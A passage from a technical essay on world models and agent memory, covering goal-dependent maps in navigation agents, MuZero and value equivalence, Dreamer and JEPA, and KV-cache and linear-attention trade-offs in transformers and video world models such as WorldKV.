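The memory stays the same size however long the agent walks, so it cannot keep everything. Wijmans and colleagues trained more decoders to recover where an agent had been a given number of steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder given the memory of a different trip. The decoders were less accurate for positions on detours, which the researchers defined as stretches of path that roughly form a loop. They marked detours by hand on 216 trips and found at least one on 62% of them. The detours averaged 101 steps.

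This helps explain the shortcuts. If the first agent enters a dead end and turns back, its memory keeps less of the dead end than of the rest of the route, so the second agent doesn't go there. Wijmans and colleagues measured how much further the first agent's path strayed from the second's than the second's strayed from the first's. This difference is large when the second agent skips detours. It was 0.52 with the transplanted memory and about 0.2 with either control.

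They conclude that the map depends on the goal and that the agent keeps only what matters for getting there. Such a memory could be sufficient for control but not for prediction. An agent that has forgotten a dead end can still walk efficiently from S to T, but it can't predict what it would bump into if it went back in. If someone moved the goal into the dead end, the agent would have to explore it again, much as Clio's robot has to look at the piano again when its task changes.

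The goal-dependence is plausible, but the evidence is mostly about detours. A more direct test would lead an agent along one path twice, with a different goal each time, and compare what the decoders can recover. Lack of space may also not be why agents forget detours. At four bytes per number, the memory is about 98,000 bits, more than ten times what the 96 × 96 grid needs at one bit per cell. An LSTM can't use all those bits reliably, so space may still matter. But the agent's reward never depended on remembering a dead end after leaving it, and that alone could explain the forgetting.

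### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the decoding with an agent that had a depth camera and got mixed results. The trained agent's memory did slightly worse than an untrained agent's by the overlap score (40.1% against 42.9%), but better by a score that weights free and blocked cells equally (61.8% against 53.1%). They suspect that networks learn to map only when nothing easier works. An agent that can see a doorway has little reason to remember it, which is also Brooks's argument. They add that a sighted agent might still remember something sparser, such as a graph of places, and fill in the details by looking.

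*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) studies an agent between these extremes. It moves through mazes of 10 × 10 cells and sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. Whenever it reaches the goal, the simulator returns it to the start with its memory intact, so it begins the next attempt with memory from earlier ones, much as the second agent began with transplanted memory. Its routes get shorter with each attempt. Across 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time, and its final routes were close to optimal.

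Jin and Jia compared the agent's memory with the shapes of its paths and found that they corresponded strongly. Disturbing the parts of the memory that best matched the paths doubled the length of the agent's routes and halved its success. Unlike the transplant, this experiment intervened on the agent that built the memory. However, Jin and Jia compared the memory with paths, not with the layout of the walls. Their results support the claim that the agent encodes direction and distance and relies on them, but an agent could do that without a map of the maze.

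In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) moved from simulation to a real robot that can see, and recorded 262 trips. They report that the robot's memory holds elements of the scene's layout and information gathered while exploring. These elements need not form a full map, so the finding is compatible with Wijmans and colleagues' suggestion that sighted agents have sparser memory.

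### Asking large models for their maps

Large vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words, so they can write their maps down. In 2024, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* concluded that the leading models of the time failed "profoundly" at basic spatial cognition, though they did well at tasks that look harder. Results in 2026 are more varied. In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) had eleven models explore simulated buildings of four to six rooms during an evacuation alarm and choose the safest room for people to gather in. In one condition, a separate program stored the model's map. In the other, the model had only the history of its images and answers, and the researchers regularly asked it to write out the whole map from memory.

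Gemini 4 Argon did well either way. Its final map correctly listed 90% of the objects it had seen when the program kept the map, and 88% when it had to remember them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 77% to 43%. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell from 56% to 29% on average. Of those 27 points, 15 were objects the models never wrote down and 12 were objects they wrote down and later left out. The larger the building, the more they left out. (La Malfa and colleagues limited or switched off step-by-step reasoning in the three commercial models to save money, so these may be underestimates.)

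This is a different kind of forgetting from the blind agents'. When the model left an object out, the old images were still in its input, so it failed to retrieve information that was still stored. A written map is also weaker evidence than a decoded one in one respect, because a model may hold information that it doesn't report, or report a map that it doesn't use. La Malfa and colleagues found signs that models do report maps they don't use. They swapped the names of the room a model had chosen and another room, but left the listed objects and doors unchanged. The open-weight models then switched to the room that now had the chosen name in 33% of cases, compared with 9% when the researchers only repeated the question. For the commercial models the figures were 22% and 5%, though Gemini 4 Argon showed no such effect.

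## Planning models that predict only value, and models that predict the whole scene

Nobody trained the blind agents to predict anything, so whatever they remembered of a house was a by-product of training for reward. Engineers can also deliberately train a model of the environment for the agent to plan with. The model can predict everything the agent will see, including details such as wallpaper, or only what affects the agent's reward. This choice determines what the model keeps and affects how long the agent takes to choose an action.

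### How MuZero plans

MuZero, a program from the company DeepMind, keeps as little as it can. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, applied it to three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules of any of them. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead with a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero replaces the simulator with three functions that it learns:

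- The representation function h turns recent observations into an internal state, which is a block of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and produces a reward and the next internal state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes an internal state and produces a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ). The policy gives a probability for each action, and the value estimates the total reward still to come (in a board game, who will win).

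To train them, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, applies h once at the start, and feeds g the next five actions that the player took. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce

Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)]

where each ℓ measures an error, u is the reward the player received, z is an estimate of the total reward that followed, and π is the policy that a search recommended at that point. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.)

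MuZero's training loss has no term that compares the internal state with the board or the screen. In chess, the state need not record where the pieces are, as long as the three predictions are accurate. MuZero uses the list of legal moves only for the current position, not deeper in its search, but the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

MuZero chooses a move with a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score

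Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after action a, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy gives that action. N(s) counts the earlier simulations that chose an action in state s, N(s, a) counts those that chose action a, and c is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not tried, MuZero runs g and f once each, adds the new state to the tree, and updates the averages along the path back to the root.

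Suppose two moves both have an average value of 0.5, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the search has tried the likely move nine times and the unlikely one once, their scores are 0.82 and 0.90, so it tries the unlikely move next. When the search ends, MuZero picks a move with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it. It also trains its policy to match these counts, so the policy gradually learns from the search results.

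In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero using searches of 800 simulations, which take about 0.1 seconds each, even though AlphaZero had the rules. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let both programs search for up to ten seconds a move, MuZero still matched AlphaZero. MuZero's internal state was therefore good enough for much deeper searches than those used in training, although it was not required to represent the board.

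On Atari, MuZero's median score was 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier system, which used no model. But search mattered less on Atari than in Go. MuZero ran 50 simulations per decision, and its scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations. The policy also played well without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate for Atari.

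### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. Many planning methods repeat one calculation, the Bellman update:

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The update gives state s the average, over the actions of policy π and the next states s′, of the immediate reward plus the discounted number for s′. Let T̃_π be the same update computed with a learned model instead of the real environment. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

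T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

For example, suppose the post robot is in a hall where the left door leads to Ann's office and the right door to Ben's. Either person can take the parcel, and handing it over earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Being in either office with the parcel is worth 1, so if γ is 0.9, going through either door is worth 0.9. A model that merges the two offices into one state gives the same values. So does a model that swaps the two doors, even though it always predicts the wrong office.

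As we add policies and functions to the two sets, fewer models pass the test. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets are rich enough, only the true model is left. They also bound how many of a model's numbers can remain free before that point. In a building with 100 rooms and a robot with four actions, the transition function has 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 free numbers. Requiring a model to agree with the true one on ten independent functions, for all four actions, can still leave up to 36,000 of those numbers free, while requiring agreement on 100 independent functions fixes them all.

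This freedom is useful when a model has limited capacity. In three small test environments, Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models were very small. A model trained to predict every transition spreads its capacity over all of them, including those that do not matter for the task.

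### Testing MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

A simplified version of MuZero's training objective pushes a model towards value equivalence, according to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), as described in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023). To test how close real MuZero models get, He and colleagues trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then measured the difference between the reward that a sequence of actions earned and the reward that the model predicted.

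For the agent's own policy, the error was almost zero over short sequences but grew steadily as the sequences lengthened to the five or ten steps used in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

The learned models were less accurate on policies other than the agent's own. Jinke He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely the sequence, the larger the error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, an early model was also inaccurate on the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model does not predict that it is better.

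He and colleagues then searched with the models. They gave all actions the same prior probability, so that the policy no longer guided the search, and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. This worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

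This test is harsher than normal play, in which MuZero has both its policy and its value estimates, but it shows that the policy saves time and keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. The Go result fits this account, because MuZero used its policy in the ten-second searches. He et al. suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the policy and value functions a better internal state. They tested only three fully observable games without randomness, so we don't know how far this applies elsewhere.

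### Dreamer: reconstructing the scene and practising in it

The Dreamer systems keep more information about the scene than models that predict only value. In the earlier versions, as Zhu explains, a recurrent network updates a compact internal state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. Training requires this state to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. The system also learns to predict the next internal state, so it can generate imagined sequences without producing an image at every step.

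Dreamer trains its policy on these sequences. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and the reward, and after a number of steps the system adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it only runs the policy. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that the third version outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them.

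Dreamer 4, the latest version, learned to play Minecraft entirely from recordings, without playing the game during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). A network with 400 million parameters compresses each frame into 256 tokens, and a second network with 1.6 billion parameters predicts how the tokens change. Obtaining diamonds in the game takes a long series of steps, such as making tools and digging, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning from recordings alone. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, but it clearly outperformed VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, with a hundredth of the data.

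Part of the gain came from the model's internal representation. Policies that imitated the recordings did better when they started from the world model than from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, or from scratch. Further training inside the model then made the policy more reliable and efficient. Dreamer 4's model can use at most the last 192 frames, less than ten seconds of play.

Reconstructing the whole image does not seem worthwhile for MuZero. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a version of MuZero that also had to predict observations. This made its model slightly more accurate but barely changed the agent's behavior. Reconstruction has been harder to remove from Dreamer. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents Dreamer-CDP, a version without reconstruction, and says that earlier attempts of this kind "consistently underperformed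 on challenging benchmarks".

This may be because rewards are often rare, while every image gives the model something to learn from. He et al. similarly suggest that richer training signals may help a model generalise when data is scarce. But reconstruction does not guarantee that the model keeps what matters. In Breakout, the ball is the most important thing on the screen, but a ball of 2 × 2 pixels covers only 0.04% of a 96 × 96 image. A model can leave it out and still reconstruct the image almost perfectly.

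### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models should predict the future without predicting pixels, a case he set out in a 2022 position paper. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant, like the movement of each leaf on the trees beside a road. A model that must predict every pixel uses capacity on the leaves. LeCun would rather train an encoder that turns each image into abstract features, and have the model predict the features of the next image. The encoder can then leave out the leaves and keep the positions of the cars. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

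Pixel prediction has another problem when several futures are possible. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A model that minimises its average error per pixel will predict a faint ball on each side, which never happens. Modern video generators avoid this blur by picking one possible future at a time, but they still have to spend computation on generating all its detail.

Systems that predict features are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. As Zhu points out, prediction becomes trivial but useless if the encoder gives every image the same features, so designers have to prevent this collapse. LeWorldModel, a recent JEPA that Zhu describes, does so by pushing the features towards a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, which they cannot have if they are all the same.

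Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, is the best-known test of the idea on robots. It first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden parts. Its developers then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to work out how an arm's movements change the features. To give the robot a task, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The robot looks for the actions that minimise

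E[dist(zₜ₊ₕ, z_g)]

where zₜ₊ₕ stands for the features that the model predicts H steps ahead, and z_g for those of the goal image. It carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

In laboratories where it had not trained, the robot picked up objects and put them elsewhere in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action. When the developers planned with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, each action took about four minutes, even though they considered only a tenth as many candidate actions. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting pixels takes more computation, but the two models also differ in size and training, so the gap can't be attributed to pixel prediction alone.

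### The case for predicting the whole scene

World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, wants models that contain much more. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) divides world models by what they produce. A renderer produces images for people to look at. A simulator produces the state of the world, with geometry and physics that people and programs can compute with. A planner produces actions.

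World Labs argues that all three need much the same knowledge. A model that represents how a cup sits on a table should be able to show the cup from any angle, predict what happens if someone pushes it, and plan how a hand could pick it up. The company hopes eventually to build a single model that does all of this. In the meantime, it considers simulators the most important of the three. Architects and engineers need accurate structure, and robots can use a simulator to practise things that would be dangerous or expensive in reality.

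World Labs is as critical of renderers as LeCun is, and gives the example of a generated drone shot of a city. The buildings look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the streets. The two disagree about what to keep instead of pixels. LeCun leaves this to an encoder, which can drop whatever is hard to predict. World Labs wants a faithful description of the scene that people can also inspect and edit.

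I think the best reason to keep the whole scene is that a simulator's builder doesn't know in advance what its users will ask. Keeping the whole scene also makes the model easier to check. An engineer can measure a table in a simulated room, but would need a probe to find out whether MuZero's internal state contains a chessboard. The claim that one model can do everything is still a prediction. World Labs itself calls the conflict between visual beauty and physical precision an open problem, and says that data on 3D objects and robot actions is scarce.

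### Searching at decision time or acting from a stored policy

A planning agent can use its model each time it has to act, or it can use the model during training and store the result as a policy. MuZero's search in Go takes 0.1 seconds per action, and V-JEPA 2's planning takes 16 seconds. Dreamer 4 does no search when it acts, so each action takes only a pass through its networks. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that even its world model runs in real time. These systems ran on different hardware and different tasks, so only the large differences mean much. A robot that has a few hundred milliseconds to choose its next movement could perhaps use MuZero's search, but not V-JEPA 2's planning.

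Dreamer acts quickly because it does the heavy computation beforehand, during training. Its developers trained the Minecraft networks on between 256 and 1,024 specialised chips. This is worthwhile if the agent will perform the same task many times, just as the post robot's big table is worthwhile if nobody locks a door.

MuZero searches during play, but its policy also learns from earlier searches, and after enough training the policy may need little further help. He and colleagues cite a later version that plays Go well with just two or four simulations per move. They also cite *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* as finding that searching after training made no significant difference in most of the environments tested. In the three games that He and colleagues tested themselves, however, MuZero with its full search did substantially better than its policy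 alone throughout training. Searching seems most useful where the policy has not yet learned the right answer, provided the model is accurate there.

The successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is a compromise between the two. For each pair of states it stores how often the agent can expect to visit the second after starting in the first, with later visits counting for less:

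M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

The symbol 1(…) equals one when the agent is in s′ at time t, and zero otherwise. If r(s′) is the reward for being in s′, the value of a state is

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) r(s′)

The agent can compute this without searching. If the rewards change, it keeps M and recomputes the sum with the new rewards.

Suppose the post robot has been taking the left door on 80% of its trips and the right door on 20%. With γ = 0.9, the row of M for the hall contains 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for Ann's office and 0.18 for Ben's. If only Ben can now accept parcels, the hall is worth 0.18 if the robot keeps its old habit, but it would be worth 0.9 if the robot always turned right.

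To choose a door, the robot needs a separate row for each action. The row for the right door has 0.9 under Ben's office, so the robot turns right immediately. This helps less in a larger building, because the numbers are correct only if the robot returns to its old habits after the first step, so it may miss the best route to a place it used to avoid. If someone locks a door, every row that depended on that door is wrong. In the building with 100 rooms, M has 10,000 numbers even without separate rows for actions, about as many as the table of routes.

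### When the reward or the task changes

The model that merges the two offices and the model that swaps the doors both worked perfectly for the old task, but both fail when a parcel arrives that only Ann may receive. The left door is now worth 0.9 and the right door is worth 0. The merged model predicts the same result for both doors, so searching longer won't show the robot which one to take. With the swapped model, the robot will confidently go to Ben.

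MuZero faces the same risk if a game's scoring changes. Its internal state may not contain the information that the new score depends on. It would then have to relearn its representation from new experience, as well as its values.

Dreamer is easier to adapt to a new reward than a model that predicts only value, because its internal state has to describe the scene. If the new reward depends on something in that state, an engineer can train a new reward predictor and retrain the policy inside the existing world model. V-JEPA 2 needs even less work, since a person can give it a different goal image. Both are still limited by what their training preserved. For example, V-JEPA 2 cannot plan towards a particular reading on a dial if its features leave out the position of the needle.

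An agent can prepare for new tasks by training on many different ones, and the theorem of Grimm and colleagues explains why this should work. Each additional value function the model must get right rules out some of the shortcuts. In the example, a single trip on which only Ann may receive the parcel is enough to rule out a model that merges the offices. But the more varied the tasks, the closer the model must come to a complete description, and the agent may not have the capacity to store one.

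In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues calculate the best possible behaviour for agents that can keep only a limited number of bits about their situation. In one example, an agent in the middle of a small grid has to reach a goal that may appear at either of two opposite edges. One bit is nearly enough, because the agent mainly needs to know which way to go. With less than one bit, its performance drops sharply.

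Dropping detail turns such an agent into a specialist when one goal is closer or more frequent than the other. If both goals are equally common and equally easy to reach, the best it can do is go to each half the time. Turner and colleagues compress what the agent needs for its policy rather than a learned model of the environment, so their results do not apply directly to MuZero or Dreamer. But they show that how much compression harms performance depends on how much the tasks conflict. If two goals require nearly the same movements, an agent can lose the distinction between them and still perform almost as well.

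## A memory of fixed size against a record that grows

A model that predicts what an agent will see also has to remember what the agent has already seen. Dreamer 4's memory covers less than ten seconds of play, so if a player leaves a house and comes back a minute later, the model has to generate the house from scratch. Neural networks that process sequences store information about the past in two main ways. A recurrent network, like the LSTM of the blind agents, keeps a state of fixed size and rewrites it at every step. A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, keeps a record of every past step and uses the whole record at each new step.

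### Keys, values and the cache

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as fragments of words or patches of an image. In each layer it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The key works like a label on a folder, the value like the folder's contents, and the query like a search term. The result of the search for token t is

oₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ ∝ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

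The sum runs over all tokens up to t, and d is the number of entries in a key. The weights wᵢ add up to one, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the network can compute them once and store them in a KV cache. *Context Compaction for World Models* (Tirmazi, 2026) gives the cache's size as 2NLDρ bytes, for N layers, L tokens, keys and values of D numbers each per layer, and ρ bytes per number. Each layer usually runs several parallel searches, called heads, and many models save memory by using one set of keys and values for each group of heads.

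A language model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128, and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers has D = 8 × 128 = 1,024, so it stores 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. That is enough memory for about 20,000 words of plain text, although a token may represent only a few letters. A history of 100,000 tokens takes 13.1 GB.

The model also has to read the whole 13.1 GB cache for each token it produces, which takes 4.4 milliseconds on a processor that reads 3 terabytes per second. The processor must also read the network's weights, but it can read them once for all the users it is handling at the same time, while each user has a separate cache. With 16 such users, the caches alone take up 210 GB.

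### A state that never grows

Linear attention avoids the growing cache by simplifying the formula. If the weight wᵢ is just qₜ · kᵢ, without the exponential, the network no longer needs the separate keys and values. It can add them into a single table S as they arrive:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ, and oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The term vₜ kₜᵀ is a d × d table that contains each number in the value multiplied by each number in the key. The table S stays the same size no matter how many tokens the network adds to it.

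The drawback is that entries interfere with each other. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so S has two numbers. If the network stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1), S is (5, 3), and a search for (1, 0) correctly returns 5. If it then stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8), S becomes (11, 11), and the same search returns 11. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but two dimensions have room for only two such keys, and 128 dimensions for only 128.

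Newer designs reduce the damage with the delta rule. To store a value, the network looks up what the table already returns for that key and adds only the difference. In the example, the table (5, 3) returns 5.4 for the third key, so the network adds 4.6 times the key instead of 10 times. A search for the newest key then returns exactly 10. A search for (1, 0) returns 7.76, which is still wrong but closer to the correct value of 5 than the 11 returned without the delta rule. Many designs also shrink the whole table slightly at each step, so that old entries fade.

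If the language model above used linear attention with 32 tables of 128 × 128 numbers in each layer, its state would take 33.6 MB, as much as a KV cache for 256 tokens. The processor could read it in about a hundredth of a millisecond, whether the model had processed 300 tokens or 3 million.

### Why a fixed state has to forget

No update rule can let a network with a fixed-size state remember arbitrarily long inputs exactly. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, and an alphabet of V symbols gives Vⁿ strings of length n. Once Vⁿ is larger than 2ᵇ, at least two strings leave the network in the same state. If the network then has to repeat what it has read, it will give the same answer for both and get at least one wrong.

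A network with 10 bits of memory can distinguish at most 1,024 strings. That is enough for all 676 two-letter strings, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, and it can copy at most 5.8% of them correctly. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved a limit of this kind for every model with a fixed-size state, and showed that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size.

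The argument concerns copying, which is the hardest case because every symbol matters. A memory of fixed size can be enough when the environment has few enough states, as in the row of four cells, where the agent needed only four numbers.

The counting limit is also much higher than the lengths at which real models fail. A state of 33.6 MB has about 268 million bits. At 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of 131,072, it could in principle hold nearly 16 million tokens. Yet Jelassi and colleagues found that recurrent models had trouble looking up one person's number in a short phone book. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat Mamba, a recurrent model with 2.8 billion.

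Seventy phone numbers take up a tiny fraction of Mamba's state, which holds millions of values, so the failure is probably due to how the model uses its state. A recurrent model has to select what to store while it reads the list, before the question identifies which name matters. If the question came first, the model would need to store just one phone number. A transformer can make the selection later, because it still has every entry when the question arrives.

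### Recall against speed

In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) varied the state size of several designs and tested how well each retrieved facts from earlier in its input. Larger states improved recall but required more memory and time to produce text. Their design, Based, combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens. Changing the size of the window and of the linear attention state let them trade recall against speed and memory use. With 1.3 billion parameters, Based produced text up to 24 times as fast as a transformer that used an optimised version of attention. It recalled more than Mamba did, but not quite as much as the transformer.

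In hybrid models, most layers have a fixed-size state and a few keep a full KV cache for exact lookups. For *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia built an 8-billion-parameter hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers. It scored on average 2.65 points higher than a comparable transformer on 12 standard tasks, and they predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast.

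By 2025, large commercial developers were using such designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. In the 32-layer example, this ratio would leave 8 layers with a cache, and 100,000 tokens would take 3.3 GB instead of 13.1 GB. Alibaba reported more than ten times the throughput of its older Qwen3-32B on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens. But Qwen3-Next uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, a tenth as many as the older model, so the new memory explains only part of the gain.

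*Kimi Linear* (2025), from Moonshot AI, is a better comparison because the developers trained a hybrid and a full-attention model in the same way. The hybrid, again with a ratio of three to one, scored higher on the tasks they tested, used up to 75% less cache and produced text up to six times as fast with a history of a million tokens. Alibaba kept the ratio in Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, which uses full attention in 15 of its 60 layers.

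MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its MiniMax-01 model in January 2025, but went back to full attention for M2 in October. Its engineers explained that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on common benchmarks, but was weaker at multi-step reasoning once they made the model larger. Common benchmarks may therefore miss some of what a smaller memory loses.

Another option is to keep attention and shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model from 2026, does this in several ways. According to Tirmazi, some layers attend only to recent tokens, others attend to a compressed selection of the past, and one layer in the upper half computes keys and values that the other upper layers reuse.

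### Redrawing a place when the viewer returns

Memory loss is easy to see in an interactive video model. Such a model generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, so it is a world model in the strict sense. When the user turns away from a house and back, the model should show the same house. Oasis, a Minecraft imitation released in late 2024, could not do this. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that a player who looked straight up at the sky and then back down would see a completely new world.

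Google's Genie models have improved on this. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025), Genie 2 remembered places out of view for about 10 seconds at most. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, state that Genie 3 has a visual memory of up to one minute, or 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second, and that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. They point out that when a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to find the relevant information from a minute ago several times per second to keep up with the user. Genie 3 does this without an explicit 3D model of the scene. They call its consistency "an emergent capability" but do not explain how it stores past information.

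Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a real-time simulation with sound, more advanced physics and steering by Google's Gemini models. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) instead gives two minutes as the maximum session length, which would reveal little about how much the model remembers within a session. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Genie 4* supports the first reading because it reports that continuous interaction can last a few minutes. It also reports Google's warning that details and objects may change over time, especially in long simulations, after several complex edits, or when the user moves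 around the scene.

### Sliding windows, retrieval and compression

*WorldKV* (Yi, Kim et al., 2026) studies two open video models that use a KV cache. In the larger one, LingBot-World-Fast, each frame produces 1,560 tokens. The cache takes 3.4 GB for three frames, or more than 700,000 bytes per token, and over 200 GB for a minute of video. (These frames are in the model's compressed format, and each may cover several frames of the finished video.) As the cache grows over that minute, the model slows from 8.9 to 3.6 frames per second.

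The usual remedy is a sliding window, in which the model keeps the keys and values of the last few frames and deletes the rest. This limits how much the model must store and read, but when the user returns to a place whose frames have left the window, the model has nothing to redraw it from.

Yi and colleagues noticed that the older keys and values would still have been useful. The smaller model, Matrix-Game-2.0, was trained on short clips and normally has a window of six frames. When they let it attend to all past frames, it could redraw places from much earlier frames, although it hadn't been trained to. When the camera turned back towards an earlier view, the model attended mostly to the frames that had shown that view.

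WorldKV therefore moves old chunks of the cache out of the window instead of deleting them, and labels each chunk with the camera's position and direction at the time. Before the model draws new frames, WorldKV finds the stored chunks with the closest position and direction and returns them to the window. The window holds 18 frames: the first 3 of the video, 9 retrieved ones, the 3 most recent and the 3 that the model is drawing. Neither model needs further training.

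Matrix-Game-2.0 receives key presses instead of camera positions, so WorldKV adds up the key presses to estimate where the camera is. This is dead reckoning, which a robot does by tracking its wheels. It ignores collisions and the true scale of the scene, but it works well enough to find the right frames. The labels form a small explicit index of places that an engineer can read, though reading the attention keys and values they point to still requires a probe. Yi and colleagues also tried ranking the chunks by how strongly the model attended to them, but this worked less well than using the camera's position on both models.

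The other half of WorldKV compresses each chunk before storage. Consecutive frames are nearly the same, so WorldKV keeps only the first frame of each three-frame chunk in full. For each token in the other two frames, it averages the similarity between the token's key and the first frame's keys, then keeps the 25% of tokens that are least similar. These usually show something new, such as a wall that has just come into view or the turning blades of a windmill. The chunk shrinks from three frames to the equivalent of 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5.

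To test the method, Yi and colleagues made 60 combinations of a scene and a camera path that returns to an earlier view. They compared the frames from the two visits using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, which is computed from the features of a trained network and is 0 for identical images. On LingBot-World-Fast, the score was 0.581 with a sliding window, 0.441 with the full cache and 0.455 with WorldKV. WorldKV ran at 4.8 frames per second, nearly as fast as the sliding window (5.1) and twice as fast as the full cache (2.4).

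On Matrix-Game-2.0, WorldKV scored 0.462, the full cache 0.529 and the sliding window 0.594, where lower is better. Yi and colleagues explain that this model's images get worse in long videos, so attending to the whole past includes attending to bad frames. They suggest that irrelevant frames may harm even the larger model's output, since in some examples it redrew a place better with WorldKV than with the full cache. Mem-0 also worked better without its stored image of the starting scene, so a memory that holds less can be more useful.

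None of these methods reproduces a place exactly. On a return visit, LingBot-World-Fast's typical pixel error was about 16% of the full brightness range with either WorldKV or the full cache, and 25% with a sliding window. Part of this error could come from small differences in camera position, which change many pixels without changing the place.

Yi and colleagues then varied how much of each chunk WorldKV keeps. The table gives the LPIPS scores, where lower is better.

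| Frames kept out of 3 | LingBot-World-Fast | Matrix-Game-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.494 | 0.474 |
| 1.25 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 1.5 | 0.455 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.456 | 0.453 |
| 2.5 | 0.456 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.459 | 0.443 |

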